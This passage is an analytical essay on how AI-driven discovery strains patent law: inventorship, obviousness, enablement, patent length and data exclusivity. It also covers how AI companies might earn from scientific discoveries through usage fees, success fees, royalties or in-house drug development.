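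The developers of a model might claim a share even under existing law. *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (IPWatchdog, 2025) describes a hypothetical researcher who finds a drug with a model that someone else trained specifically to design molecules. If the developer counted as a joint inventor, they could become a co-owner of the patent without meeting the researcher. That could destroy much of the patent's value, because a co-owner of a US patent can license it to a competitor without the other owners' permission and keep the money, unless the owners have agreed otherwise.

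A scientist who trained a model to solve one narrow problem, and knew roughly what the answer would look like, has a plausible claim to a patent on the result. The claim is weak for the developers of a general model, who had no particular molecule in mind. Giving them the patent anyway would give a few AI companies rights to discoveries across every industry, on top of what customers already pay them for access.

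The remaining option is to let nobody own the invention and let anyone use it. That is probably already the law for inventions that no person conceived. Abbott objects that it would discourage companies from developing new treatments. The objection is persuasive for drugs, because someone still has to pay for the trials even if the molecule cost almost nothing to find. It is less persuasive for a software improvement that a company can use immediately.

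A rule that no one can hold the patent would also be hard to enforce. Companies would have a strong reason to keep a scientist involved and name them as the inventor, and AI drug companies already keep people in their decisions partly to protect their patents. The rule would mainly deny patents to companies that were careless or honest about the AI's role. Letting the owner file would at least remove the reason to pretend that a person was the inventor, but it would grant exclusive rights over many more machine-made inventions. The existing test works badly for automated laboratories, but it can work for ordinary AI-assisted research, where people still choose and refine the candidates, if courts accept that selection is enough.

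### Discoveries that nobody can patent

Some discoveries cannot be patented even when a human makes them. US courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, including mathematical theorems. The European patent treaty also excludes discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods "as such".

The law is less clear-cut for products of nature. Myriad Genetics found two human genes in which mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and patented the isolated DNA. In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that separating a gene from the surrounding DNA does not make it an invention, however difficult or valuable the work. But it allowed patents on a version that scientists make in the laboratory by leaving out stretches of the natural sequence.

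If an AI system found a useful enzyme in a soil bacterium, nobody could patent the unmodified enzyme in the United States. A company might patent an altered enzyme, or a new way of using the natural one, if a person conceived it. European law, by contrast, allows patents on natural material that someone has isolated and found a use for. American plant patents follow a principle similar to the one in the Myriad decision. Under the USPTO guidance, an applicant must have helped to create a new plant, so finding one in a field and growing copies is not enough.

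Mathematical theorems generally can't be patented. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a 90-year-old question about the equations for fluid flow. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* (2026) reports that it took 10,000 agents 88 hours. OpenAI has no exclusive right to the result, and neither would a professor who had found the same proof by hand. Copyright can protect the wording of a human-written paper, but anyone may use the theorem in it.

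A practical use of mathematics can still be patentable. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a process for moulding rubber in which a computer repeatedly applied a well-known equation to decide when to open the press. The patent covered the moulding process and left the equation free for others to use. An engineer who used the Navier–Stokes proof to design a better pump could patent the pump without owing OpenAI anything for the theorem.

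Whoever proves a theorem can earn money from it in other ways. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, and a famous proof can attract customers to the company whose model found it. A company could also keep a proof secret while it developed applications. But it would give up the prize and the publicity, and it could not stop anyone else from proving the theorem and publishing the proof.

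## Whether patents still protect when inventing is cheap

An application that names a genuine human inventor can still fail because the invention was obvious. Under the rule of non-obviousness (in Europe, "inventive step"), an invention can't be patented if an ordinary worker in the field would have found it obvious from what was already public, known as the prior art. The US Supreme Court applied an early version in 1851, when it rejected a patent on making doorknobs from clay or porcelain instead of metal or wood. If AI makes the ordinary worker far more inventive, the rule could exclude much of what people now patent.

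### If the ordinary researcher uses AI

Courts judge obviousness from the viewpoint of an imaginary "person having ordinary skill in the art", who knows all the relevant prior art and has ordinary creativity but does not set out to innovate. Abbott argues in *Everything Is Obvious* that once inventive AI systems become the standard way to do research in a field, the skilled person should be such a system. Patents would then go only to inventions that the standard system could not easily produce.

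Since people are bad at guessing what would be obvious to a machine, Abbott suggests testing whether standard AI systems can reproduce the invention. Suppose a company claims a molecule that blocks a protein in the lungs. An examiner could give an ordinary model the protein and the literature published before the filing date, and refuse the patent if the molecule was among the model's first hundred suggestions. The bar would rise as models improved. Abbott also considers the limiting case, in which every invention would be obvious to commonly used machines and patents in their present form would end.

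The test is hard to run because a model trained after the filing date may have been trained on descriptions of the invention, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026) discusses a proposal for the patent office to keep old models, perhaps one for each month or even each day.

US courts have moved slightly toward Abbott's position. In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a dispute over heart-monitoring technology, the Federal Circuit accepted that the skilled person could use machine learning generally, beyond the exact uses that earlier publications described. That assumes the skilled person has a known technique, which is much less than having a system that invents. An older US ruling also held that a technique can be routine even if it takes a lot of time and money. But under the patent statute, how an invention was made cannot count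 against its patentability, so a discovery is not obvious merely because it cost little.

Drug companies reply to Abbott that a person with access to AI has extraordinary skill, not ordinary skill. Others object that the best systems are too expensive for most researchers, though this objection weakens as laboratories adopt them. The patent law blog Written Description (2018) agrees with Abbott that the standard should depend on the cost of inventing, but doubts that redefining the skilled person would achieve this, because that person's level of skill decides few cases.

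AI could even make some inventions look less obvious. Prior art excludes confidential data, so the skilled person cannot use a drug company's unpublished experiments. Ni points out that a molecule the company's AI found easily from those experiments may look surprising to everybody else. Abbott expects private data to become the most likely route to a patent. A strict standard could therefore favour companies with decades of unpublished results over a university that uses public data and an ordinary model.

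A discovery from July 2026 shows how much the choice of skilled person matters. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, but the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with help from a researcher who was not an expert in the relevant branch of mathematics. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

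Nobody could patent the mathematics, but it would be hard to decide whether an engineering invention with the same history was obvious. Courts treat the failure of others as evidence that an invention was not obvious, so two years of expert review would count in its favour. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. If every competent researcher had the same model, finding such an invention might be ordinary work.

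The US patent office has not adopted Abbott's standard. It asked for comments on AI, prior art and the skilled person in April 2024, according to Mondaq's *Patent Obviousness in the AI Era*. Its November 2025 guidance covered only inventorship and set no standard for inventiveness, according to AIPPI's *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*. Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* reports that officials require the office's own AI tools to assume a conventional skilled person, and that the officials are watching for new rulings. English law has a precedent for a stricter test. In a 1989 case about human growth hormone, a judge assumed the imaginary research team had the best equipment available.

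### Inventions that a machine published first

A company that wanted to block its rivals' patents could ask a model to describe a million variations on their products, then publish the descriptions online. Anyone who later invented one of those variations could not patent it, because it would no longer be new.

A published list of predicted crystal structures should not stop a later patent on one of them if the list gives no way to make them. To defeat a claim to a new compound, an earlier document must let a skilled person make the compound without excessive experimentation. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but that checking them takes expensive calculations and laboratory work.

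A list of molecules with workable recipes for making them is a bigger threat to patents. US law does not require the earlier document to show that a compound is useful, so the list could block a patent on a molecule years before anybody learned that it treated a disease. The person who discovered the treatment could patent only that use. Such patents are harder to enforce, because a doctor can prescribe a cheap version sold for another purpose.

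Examiners will have trouble telling the two kinds of list apart. Lisa Ouellette and two co-authors expect AI to lead patent offices to refuse more good applications because of machine-written documents that don't really disclose the invention, and to grant more patents that explain too little. Stanford Law School summarises their work in *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

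### How a patent helps its owner's rivals

A patent must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, a requirement called enablement. Rivals can read the explanation and look for something that does the same job but falls outside the patent's claims. Chemists have long looked for alternative molecules this way, and an AI system could propose a thousand of them in an afternoon.

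Courts limit how far patent holders can protect themselves with broader claims. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected Amgen's claims to a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies because the company, which had identified 26 of them, had not taught others how to make the full class.

Patent owners can also use AI to search for compounds related to their own molecule and file further claims, which keep the original filing date if the first application already supports them. Ni worries that drug companies will build thickets of minor patents this way. Owners also have a head start on rivals, because patent offices normally don't publish an application until 18 months after the first filing.

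Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery. The danger seems greater for inventions that need little testing. A rival who gets around a drug patent with a new molecule must still pay for its trials, but one who gets around a software patent can start selling almost immediately.

Applicants also have to decide how much to reveal about their AI systems. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) warns that too little detail can invalidate a patent, while a full account of the model and its training data shows competitors how to copy the system. The choice is easier for a drug molecule because, as IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) explains, the patent has to describe how to make and use the compound, but not how the company found it. Companies that use only AI to find drugs usually leave the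 AI out of the application, so they can patent the molecule and keep the method secret.

### More applications than examiners can check

Lawyers' fees used to discourage speculative patent applications, but AI is making them cheap to draft. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said at an October 2026 conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted applications in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*.

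Suppose a patent would be worth $1 million. If an application costs $20,000, it is worth filing when the chance of success is above 2 percent. If it costs $2,000, it is worth filing when the chance is above 0.2 percent. Mandel, a law professor, used a mathematical model to reach the related conclusion that when decisions on obviousness are unpredictable, people file too many applications for obvious inventions and the patent office grants too many of them.

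Examiners could use AI to keep up, but early results are mixed. In October 2025, the US patent office began a trial that sends applicants up to ten earlier documents chosen by AI before an examiner looks at the application. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) reports that by mid-April the office had received 169 requests for 3,200 places, even though it had waived the $450 fee. One attorney found three of the ten documents barely relevant and the other seven useless. This is one complaint about an early version, and search tools will probably improve. Better searches would also find more reasons to refuse applications, which would help examiners handle the flood of applications but would not address the rising standard of obviousness.

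Delays in granting patents matter more as technology speeds up. US applicants commonly wait about two years for a decision, and they generally can't stop a competitor until the patent is granted. The patent therefore comes too late for an invention that a better one will replace within a year.

### How long a patent needs to last

The usual economic case for patents is that they let inventors recover what they spent. Suppose an invention costs C and earns a profit of π each year while the owner can exclude rivals. With a discount rate of r, the shortest period T that repays the cost solves:

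π(1 − e^(−rT)) / r = C

The left side is the value today of T years of profit. Solving for T gives −ln(1 − rC/π) / r. T is the number of years of protected sales. A drug gets far fewer of these than the 20 years of its patent, because the patent term runs during clinical trials, before the drug can be sold.

The figures below are illustrative. Each case assumes a profit of $20 million in the first year and a discount rate of 8 percent.

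| Case | Cost to repay | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 million | 6.4 years |
| AI cuts the whole cost by 90% | $10 million | 0.5 years |
| $80 million is clinical trials, and AI cuts only the rest by 90% | $82 million | 5.0 years |
| Same, but rivals' alternatives erode profit by 10% a year | $82 million | 7.4 years |
| Same, but profit erodes by 20% a year | $82 million | No period is long enough |

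In the third row, a 90 percent saving on discovery shortens the necessary protection by less than a year and a half, so cheaper discovery changes the case for drug patents less than it might seem. The last two rows add the gradual loss of profit that Nordhaus called λ, by replacing r with r + λ in the formula. When λ is 20 percent a year, even a permanent patent would bring in only $71 million in present value. If AI lets rivals get around patents quickly, longer patents won't solve the problem.

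*AI-Generated Inventions* (2024) makes the same distinction between the cost of inventing and the cost of bringing an invention to market. It finds the case for patents uncertain if they reward only the inventing, since a machine needs no incentive, although someone has to pay to build it. The case is stronger where a company must still spend money on development and testing. The paper's evidence is the low licensing rate of government patents before the Bayh-Dole Act. That evidence is open to Eisenberg's objection that contractors had not wanted many of those patents.

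Anthropic put the cost of using the model for the HAWK discovery at roughly $100,000. If a commercial invention cost that much and earned $1 million a year, it would earn that back in about five weeks. But the $100,000 excludes the researcher's pay, the cost of training the model and any unsuccessful searches. Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. In a separate project, the model took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

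Drugs are at the other extreme. Ni collects estimates of the research cost of a new drug, which range from $314 million to $4.46 billion. Tomašev and colleagues use $2.6 billion and note that the cost has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation. In the illustration, a 22.5 percent rise in trial costs would cancel the whole saving from AI, and on that trend, that rise would take less than three years. AI could itself raise trial costs if many more candidate drugs compete for the same volunteers.

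### The best length is not the shortest one

The break-even formula gives how long a patent on a given invention must last for its owner to recover the cost of inventing it. In *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969), Nordhaus considered how long a patent should last when a longer one encourages more research but also keeps prices high for longer.

In the earlier example, a part costs $100 to make until somebody finds a way to make it for $90. While the patent lasts, the owner can keep the price at $100. If customers buy a million parts a year, the owner gains $10 million a year. When the patent expires, the price falls to $90. If customers then buy 1.1 million parts a year, the extra 100,000 are worth between $90 and $100 each to their buyers, an average gain of $5 over cost. Each additional year of patent therefore costs society the $500,000 gain from those extra sales, and also moves $10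 million from customers to the owner.

In Nordhaus's theory, a patent has the best length when the benefit of the extra research that one more year would encourage equals this loss. The loss grows with the square of the cost saving, because a bigger saving means both more missed sales and a bigger missed gain on each. Larger savings therefore tend to favor shorter patents. Cheap AI research also favors shorter patents if the discovery would happen anyway, since the extra year then encourages no additional research. But if a slightly higher reward would lead companies to run many more useful searches, the best patent could be longer than the break-even one.

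Governments can't easily adjust patent length for each industry because World Trade Organization rules require members to offer at least 20 years from filing. Medicines Law & Policy's *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery* points out that drug companies have spent decades arguing for stronger protection because research was becoming more expensive. By that reasoning, protection should shrink if AI makes research cheaper. This is a fair argument, but it requires AI to lower the total cost of an approved drug, including the cost of failures, and not just the cost of finding molecules.

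### Protection without a patent

A company can keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. Oppenheimer (2025) describes patents as an incentive to give up trade secrets, so weaker patents give companies less reason to disclose their inventions. Secrecy suits a factory process or a program on the company's own servers, which customers never see. It does little to protect a drug molecule, which a competitor can identify from a tablet.

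AI also makes secrets less safe by making them easier to rediscover, which the law allows anybody to do. If five rivals each have an independent one-in-five chance of finding the same process in a year, the secret has a 33 percent chance of lasting that year. A rival could also patent the process, although US law generally lets a company that had already used it commercially for at least a year keep using it.

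Being first to market can be enough protection when an invention costs little to develop. The $10 million invention in the table needs only half a year without competition, and a company might get that because rivals need time to copy the product and win customers. The $82 million drug needs five years, which a head start alone is unlikely to provide.

Data exclusivity also protects new drugs, by temporarily banning copies that rely on their trial results. In the United States, it lasts five years for most new chemical drugs and 12 years for biologics, medicines made from living cells. It applies whether or not the drug has a patent, so it would protect a molecule that an AI system invented alone or that any researcher would have found obvious. A rival could still run its own trials, but few would spend that much to sell a copy.

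Five years is just long enough to recover the cost of the $82 million drug. For a drug that cost $2.6 billion, the company would need a profit of about $630 million a year to recover the money in five years, or $340 million a year over 12. Xtandi, with sales of $1.9 billion in 2015, might have made $630 million a year in profit, but many drugs with lower sales would not. Governments could lengthen the period, which would keep prices high for longer, or pay for trials in other ways, such as prizes.

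### Secrecy or free use

Defenders of strong patents argue that without them, companies will hide their discoveries and other researchers will waste money repeating them. Some evidence supports this. *AI-Generated Inventions* cites research which found that when the US government kept patent applications secret during the Second World War, fewer later inventions built on them. It also cites a study which found that local inventors patented more after a public patent library opened.

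But patents on AI discoveries reveal less than this argument implies. They describe the molecule but not the model and data that produced it, and contracts between drug companies and their AI suppliers usually forbid sharing those details. The public wouldn't lose this information if patents were weaker, because patents don't provide it now. Weaker patents are more worrying for factory processes, because a patent may be the only way outsiders ever learn how a process works.

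The opposite argument is that weak patents leave more inventions free for everyone to use. That is probably right where an invention needs no further investment and the product reveals how it works, because competing firms would adopt it at once and customers would receive nearly all the gain. Abbott likewise suggests that once the average researcher is inventive, patents may no longer be needed to encourage invention, and cheaper methods may serve their other purposes.

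Neither argument works well for an untested drug, since somebody still has to pay for the trials. Data exclusivity can solve that problem without a patent, but the money then goes to the company that ran the trials rather than to whoever found the molecule.

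## How AI companies earn from scientific discoveries

If the company that paid for a new drug's trials gets most of the money from it, an AI company whose model found the molecule needs another way to earn from the discovery. It can charge for use of the model, charge only when the model produces a result, take a royalty or shares in the customer's business, or make the discovery itself and sell it. AI companies now earn mostly from subscriptions and usage fees, which already bring in a lot. Anthropic's revenue for half a year reached $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), an article on the company's filing to list its shares.

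### What customers own when they pay for use

Companies that build an AI model into their own software usually pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. The price doesn't depend on what the answer is worth, so the formula for a drug that later earns billions costs no more than a useless answer of the same length.

Business customers also keep the output they get from the models. Under OpenAI's standard business contract, the customer owns all output, and OpenAI "hereby assigns" any rights it might have, which is nearly the wording that decided *Stanford v. Roche*. *Customer Output Ownership and IP Assignment*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, shows the same clause in the May 2026 version. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar assignment and bar Anthropic from training models on what business customers submit or receive. In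 its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which cover developers' access to its Gemini models, Google promises not to claim ownership of generated content.

Owning the output gives a customer limited protection, because these contracts bind only the customer and the AI company. Google reserves the right to generate the same content for others, and OpenAI warns that its output may not be unique. If two drug companies got the same molecule, each would own its output, but only the first to file could patent it. The AI company also transfers only the rights it has, and it may have none if no person conceived the molecule.

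The assignment clause does reduce the risk to customers that a model's developers turn out to be joint inventors. If the developers had assigned their rights to the AI company, the clause would probably pass those rights to the customer. But it covers "outputs" and doesn't mention patents, so a cautious drug company would want a clearer promise.

All three companies restrict how customers can compete with them. OpenAI forbids using output to develop competing AI models. Google had a similar ban in May 2026, along with a ban on clinical use, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Customers can own a new battery or enzyme, but they can't freely use the output for research on rival AI, a field where AI already does much of the research.

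Anthropic's ban is broader because it covers building any "competing product or service". The phrase most naturally means a rival AI service. But if Anthropic started selling drugs, the ban, read literally, might stop customers from using its model Claude to design competing drugs. Drug companies would probably insist on clearer wording.

Customers also take on some legal risk with the output. Anthropic promises to defend them against claims that its output violates somebody's intellectual property, but it excludes claims over "the practice of a patented invention contained in an Output". If Claude suggests a molecule that another company has patented and the customer makes it, the customer has to handle any lawsuit itself. OpenAI's promise to its developers does cover infringing output, but the exceptions in its *Service Terms* include cases where the customer knew or should have known that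 the output was likely to infringe. That exception might apply to a drug company that skipped the usual patent search.

### Charging only for results

In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* relayed a report that a few of OpenAI's largest customers pay only when the AI completes a job, such as handling a customer-support request from start to finish. OpenAI has not announced the arrangement, and the prices are unknown. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* describes how Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, openly charges this way.

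Support requests suit this kind of pricing because there are many of them and both sides soon know whether the AI solved the problem. Even so, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that it is difficult to tell whether a saving came from the software or from the customer's own efforts. This would be much harder in drug research, where approval comes years after the model's suggestion and hundreds of people have worked on the drug by then.

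An AI company could instead charge for an earlier result that a laboratory can check. In 2026, the drugmaker GSK ran this kind of test with Chai Discovery, a start-up that licenses protein-design models to drug companies. GSK chose the targets and Chai sent it protein sequences. GSK then made the proteins in its own laboratory and found at least one that bound to each target. A contract could set a fee for each target that at least one protein binds to, and neither side could easily dispute the result. But most molecules that bind to a target never become drugs, so the fee would be small compared with the value of an approved drug.

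### OpenAI's proposal to take a royalty

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested other ways the company might earn from science. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) expected that as AI moved into drug discovery and other research, licensing, agreements based on intellectual property, and pricing by outcome would "share in the value created". On OpenAI's podcast, she said that if a customer used OpenAI's technology to find a successful drug, the company could get "a licensed portion of all its sales" (reproduced in 1001rss, *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*). At Davos that month, she spoke of taking a "license to the drug that is discovered", and The Information reported that OpenAI planned to take a cut of its customers' discoveries.

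Many people took this to include ordinary users. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that Friar had meant licensing or partnerships that large organisations had asked about. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reported that any such deal would be a separate agreement with a company and would not affect individual users, and that OpenAI was not doing this yet. That fits the standard contract, under which OpenAI gives up its rights in the output. The company could get a royalty only from a customer who had agreed to pay one.

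On February 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" from its discoveries. OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, published the next day by the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) argues that drug companies would refuse to give up a share of a drug's revenue in return for free AI, because the bottleneck in medicine is trials, not discovery. Albergotti reports that AI-designed drugs do better than others in the first phase of trials, which tests safety, but are no more likely to win approval. Albergotti therefore compares the proposal to offering Stephen King free Microsoft Word for a share of his next book.

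Comparing a chemistry model to Word is a little unfair, because Word doesn't write any of the plot and the model may design most of the molecule. But King would also refuse to share his earnings with Microsoft because he could write on something else, and the same applies to AI models if several are equally good. The evidence on approvals is also thin, since few AI-designed drugs have got that far. Insilico's rentosertib, one of the most advanced, is still in Phase III.

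Altman supports the plan because he expects scientific discovery with AI to need so much capital that OpenAI might act as an investor in some projects. Friar adds that a royalty gives OpenAI and its customer a shared interest in the drug's success. A small company with a good idea and no cash might well accept those terms. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI also paid for trials, because free use of a model saves a drug company only a small part of its costs.

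In April, OpenAI agreed to help the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk use AI in research, manufacturing and sales. The companies did not disclose financial terms, Fidler reported in the trade site BioPharma Dive. Neither answered when asked whether the deal included a share of drug sales, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*. The deal may include a royalty, but the companies have published nothing that shows one.

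OpenAI owns shares in companies that work on biology. It led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio in November 2025, according to MergerLinks (2025), a database of company deals. It has also invested in Chai Discovery, which started out in OpenAI's offices. Shareholders gain from everything a company does, so they don't have to establish which discovery came from which model. They can also sell their shares before any drug reaches patients, but later funding rounds usually shrink an early investor's percentage.

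### How AI drug-discovery contracts pay

Specialist AI drug companies already receive royalties. A pharmaceutical company typically pays them a fee on signing, then milestone payments if the drug reaches agreed stages, such as the start of human trials or approval. If the drug goes on sale, the pharmaceutical company also pays a royalty, often "tiered" so that the percentage rises as sales grow.

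In March 2026 Eli Lilly signed a deal of this kind with Insilico, which news reports valued at up to $2.75 billion. Only $115 million of that, about 4 percent, was upfront, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026). The other $2.6 billion or so depends on milestones, and royalties would be extra. Lilly got exclusive worldwide rights to develop and sell the drugs. The same caution applies to other headline figures, such as BioWorld's potential $2.56 billion for a January deal between Sanofi and the year-old company Earendil Labs, and $888 million for one between Insilico and Servier.

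A contract's headline value can be much higher than what an AI company should expect to receive. Suppose a drug company agrees to pay it $20 million upfront, $30 million if human trials begin, $150 million on approval and $300 million if sales pass a high threshold. The headline value is $500 million. If the chances of the three later payments are 50, 10 and 5 percent, each is worth $15 million on average. The AI company would receive an average of $65 million in total, about an eighth of the headline value, though in most cases it would receive less.

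Insilico can ask for a royalty because, besides selling access to software, it develops and patents its own molecules, which it can license to the highest bidder. When a drug company pays for the discovery work from the beginning, the contract typically assigns the molecule to that company, according to Henderson in *Data sharing and IP in AI drug discovery*. Buyers want to know that no AI supplier will make a claim on a drug after they have paid for it, so they would worry if a general AI company asked for a licence to their drugs.

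Chai Discovery has chosen to sell only software. By October 2026 it had signed six drug companies in nine months, with about 40 employees and no drugs of its own, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company. Investors valued Chai at $3.8 billion that July. The drug industry has long believed that software fees are limited and that large returns come from owning a stake in the drug. Chai's chief executive, Josh Meier, thinks AI now creates enough value to change that. The valuation suggests that investors agree, but it is not evidence of what drug companies pay.

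### Comparing the payments for one drug

Suppose a drug has a 10 percent chance of success and would have lifetime sales of $10 billion if it succeeded. The table compares four ways for an AI company to earn from the drug, excluding the cost of running the model.

| Arrangement | If the drug fails | If it succeeds | Average before discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million usage fee | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
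| $50 million fee, due only on success | Nothing | $50 million | $5 million |
| 3% royalty | Nothing | $300 million | $30 million |
| AI company develops the drug itself | Loses $200 million | Gains $2.8 billion | $100 million |

The last row is based on the assumptions that development and trials cost $200 million whether or not the drug succeeds, and that a successful drug earns 30 percent of its sales as profit before that cost is subtracted.

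With the usage fee, the drug company bears all the risk. With the success fee or the royalty, the AI company may earn nothing for its work, though the drug company still risks the much larger cost of the trials. An AI company can reduce its risk by backing many drugs. If the drugs succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of the royalties pays anything is 35 percent with ten such royalties and about half a percent with 50.

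The $30 million royalty is six times the usage fee, but it would arrive much later. OpenAI puts the average time from finding a drug target to US approval at roughly 10 to 15 years. If the sales came 15 years from now on average, the royalty would be worth $7.2 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent. If they came after 20 years, it would be worth $4.5 million, less than the fee.

Because of this delay, such a deal might appeal most to companies that pay a lot to raise money. A start-up that can raise money only at 20 percent a year would value the royalty it gives up at about $1.9 million today, so it would trade it for $5 million of AI. An AI company using a 10 percent rate would value the same royalty at $7.2 million, so both sides would gain. A large drugmaker that can raise money at 8 percent would value it at $9.5 million and would rather pay the fee. Weil said interest in such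 partnerships had come from large organisations, but the royalty makes more financial sense for small ones.

If customers can choose how to pay, they have a reason to offer royalties on their worst projects. Suppose a drug company has one drug with a 19 percent chance of success and another with a 1 percent chance. Ignoring the delay before royalties are paid, a 3 percent royalty would cost it an average of $57 million on the promising drug and $3 million on the poor one. It would therefore pay the $5 million fee for the promising drug and offer the royalty on the poor one. The AI company could avoid this by taking a share of both drugs or of the whole drug company, or by learning to judge drugs as well as its customers do.

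A 3 percent royalty is also a lot to ask. Based on published figures, the entire royalty for discovering Xtandi was somewhere between 2 and 4 percent of sales. Even at 3 percent, royalties would add little to a large AI company's income. To match Anthropic's current revenue, a 3 percent royalty would have to cover about $1.1 trillion of drug sales a year, more than 500 times Xtandi's 2015 sales.

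### When competition would prevent a royalty

A customer will agree to a royalty only if it can't get a better deal elsewhere. Suppose a rival AI company charges a flat fee F for a model that gives the drug a chance of success q, and the first company's model gives it a chance p. Before discounting, the customer should accept a royalty rate s only if:

s × p × S ≤ F + (p − q) × V

S is the drug's lifetime sales if it succeeds, and V is what success is worth to the customer before subtracting what it pays for AI. The left side is the average royalty, and the right side is the fee the customer avoids plus the value of the higher chance of success.

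In the earlier example, S is $10 billion, p is 10 percent and F is $5 million. If the rival's model is just as good, the highest possible royalty is 0.5 percent, which costs the customer the same as the fee. If success is worth $2 billion, a 3 percent royalty is acceptable only if the better model raises the drug's chance of success by at least 1.25 percentage points, from 8.75 to 10 percent. A model that only finds the same molecule a month sooner probably wouldn't be worth that much.

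Large drug companies already buy from several AI companies. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Novo Nordisk adopted Anthropic's research product, Claude Science, five months after its deal with OpenAI. Sanofi has had agreements with OpenAI and also uses Claude. Businesses are sending more of their work to cheaper models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026). A customer who disliked OpenAI's terms could ask Claude the same question, and free models that companies can run on their own computers would limit prices even if the leading AI companies all asked for royalties.

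An AI company could still charge a royalty if its model were clearly better at something valuable and stayed better long enough for the company to negotiate a contract. GSK research executive Christopher Austin says GSK looked at every firm that designs proteins with AI and was very selective, so the best specialist models may not be interchangeable. But leading versions of general models have lost much of their share of sales on OpenRouter within months. An AI company could also earn a royalty by supplying something scarcer than a model, such as money for trials, but it would then earn much of that royalty as an investor.

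### Making discoveries in-house

An AI company that develops its own drug doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay a royalty. Anthropic has moved furthest toward developing its own drugs. In September 2026 it announced a biology laboratory, and in October it bought Mithril Medicine, which had one full-time employee and was developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026) reports that Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to run experiments across 11 contract laboratories and took a treatment from idea to results in mice in under 18 months.

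Most of the other purchases help AI companies sell tools. In April, Anthropic bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for roughly $400 million, and the start-up's staff joined a group that makes software for the biotechnology industry (Muppidi and Palazzolo, *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*). Coefficient Bio had fewer than ten employees (BioSpace, *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*), so Anthropic paid more than $40 million per employee. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents track drug projects and warn of delays, to add to its Rosalind tools for life scientists. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as looking for growth beyond coding and cybersecurity.

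Anthropic has presented medicine to investors as a large opportunity. Its share prospectus raises the possibility of AI curing diseases such as cancer, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. Anthropic could profit by selling Claude to the companies that find cures, so the prospectus doesn't mean it expects to own them.

Developing drugs in-house is the most profitable option in the table before discounting, but the delay matters even more here because the company pays for trials long before it sells anything. At a 10 percent discount rate, an average profit of $300 million arriving after 15 years is worth $72 million today. The $200 million of costs would equal $77 million today even if the average payment came ten years from now, so the drug would lose money. If AI raised the chance of success from 10 to 15 percent, the profit would be worth $108 million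 today and the project would make money. Finding candidates faster is therefore not enough, and Albergotti's claim that AI-designed drugs win approval no more often than others is a bigger problem for in-house development than for a usage fee.

AI companies can earn more easily from discoveries about AI itself. If OpenAI's agents find a cheaper way to train a model, the company can use the method at once, without trials, a patent or a partner. It can keep the method secret and earn from it through the fees it already charges. Such research is probably the most valuable that AI companies do in-house today, though they don't report its returns separately from the rest of their revenue.

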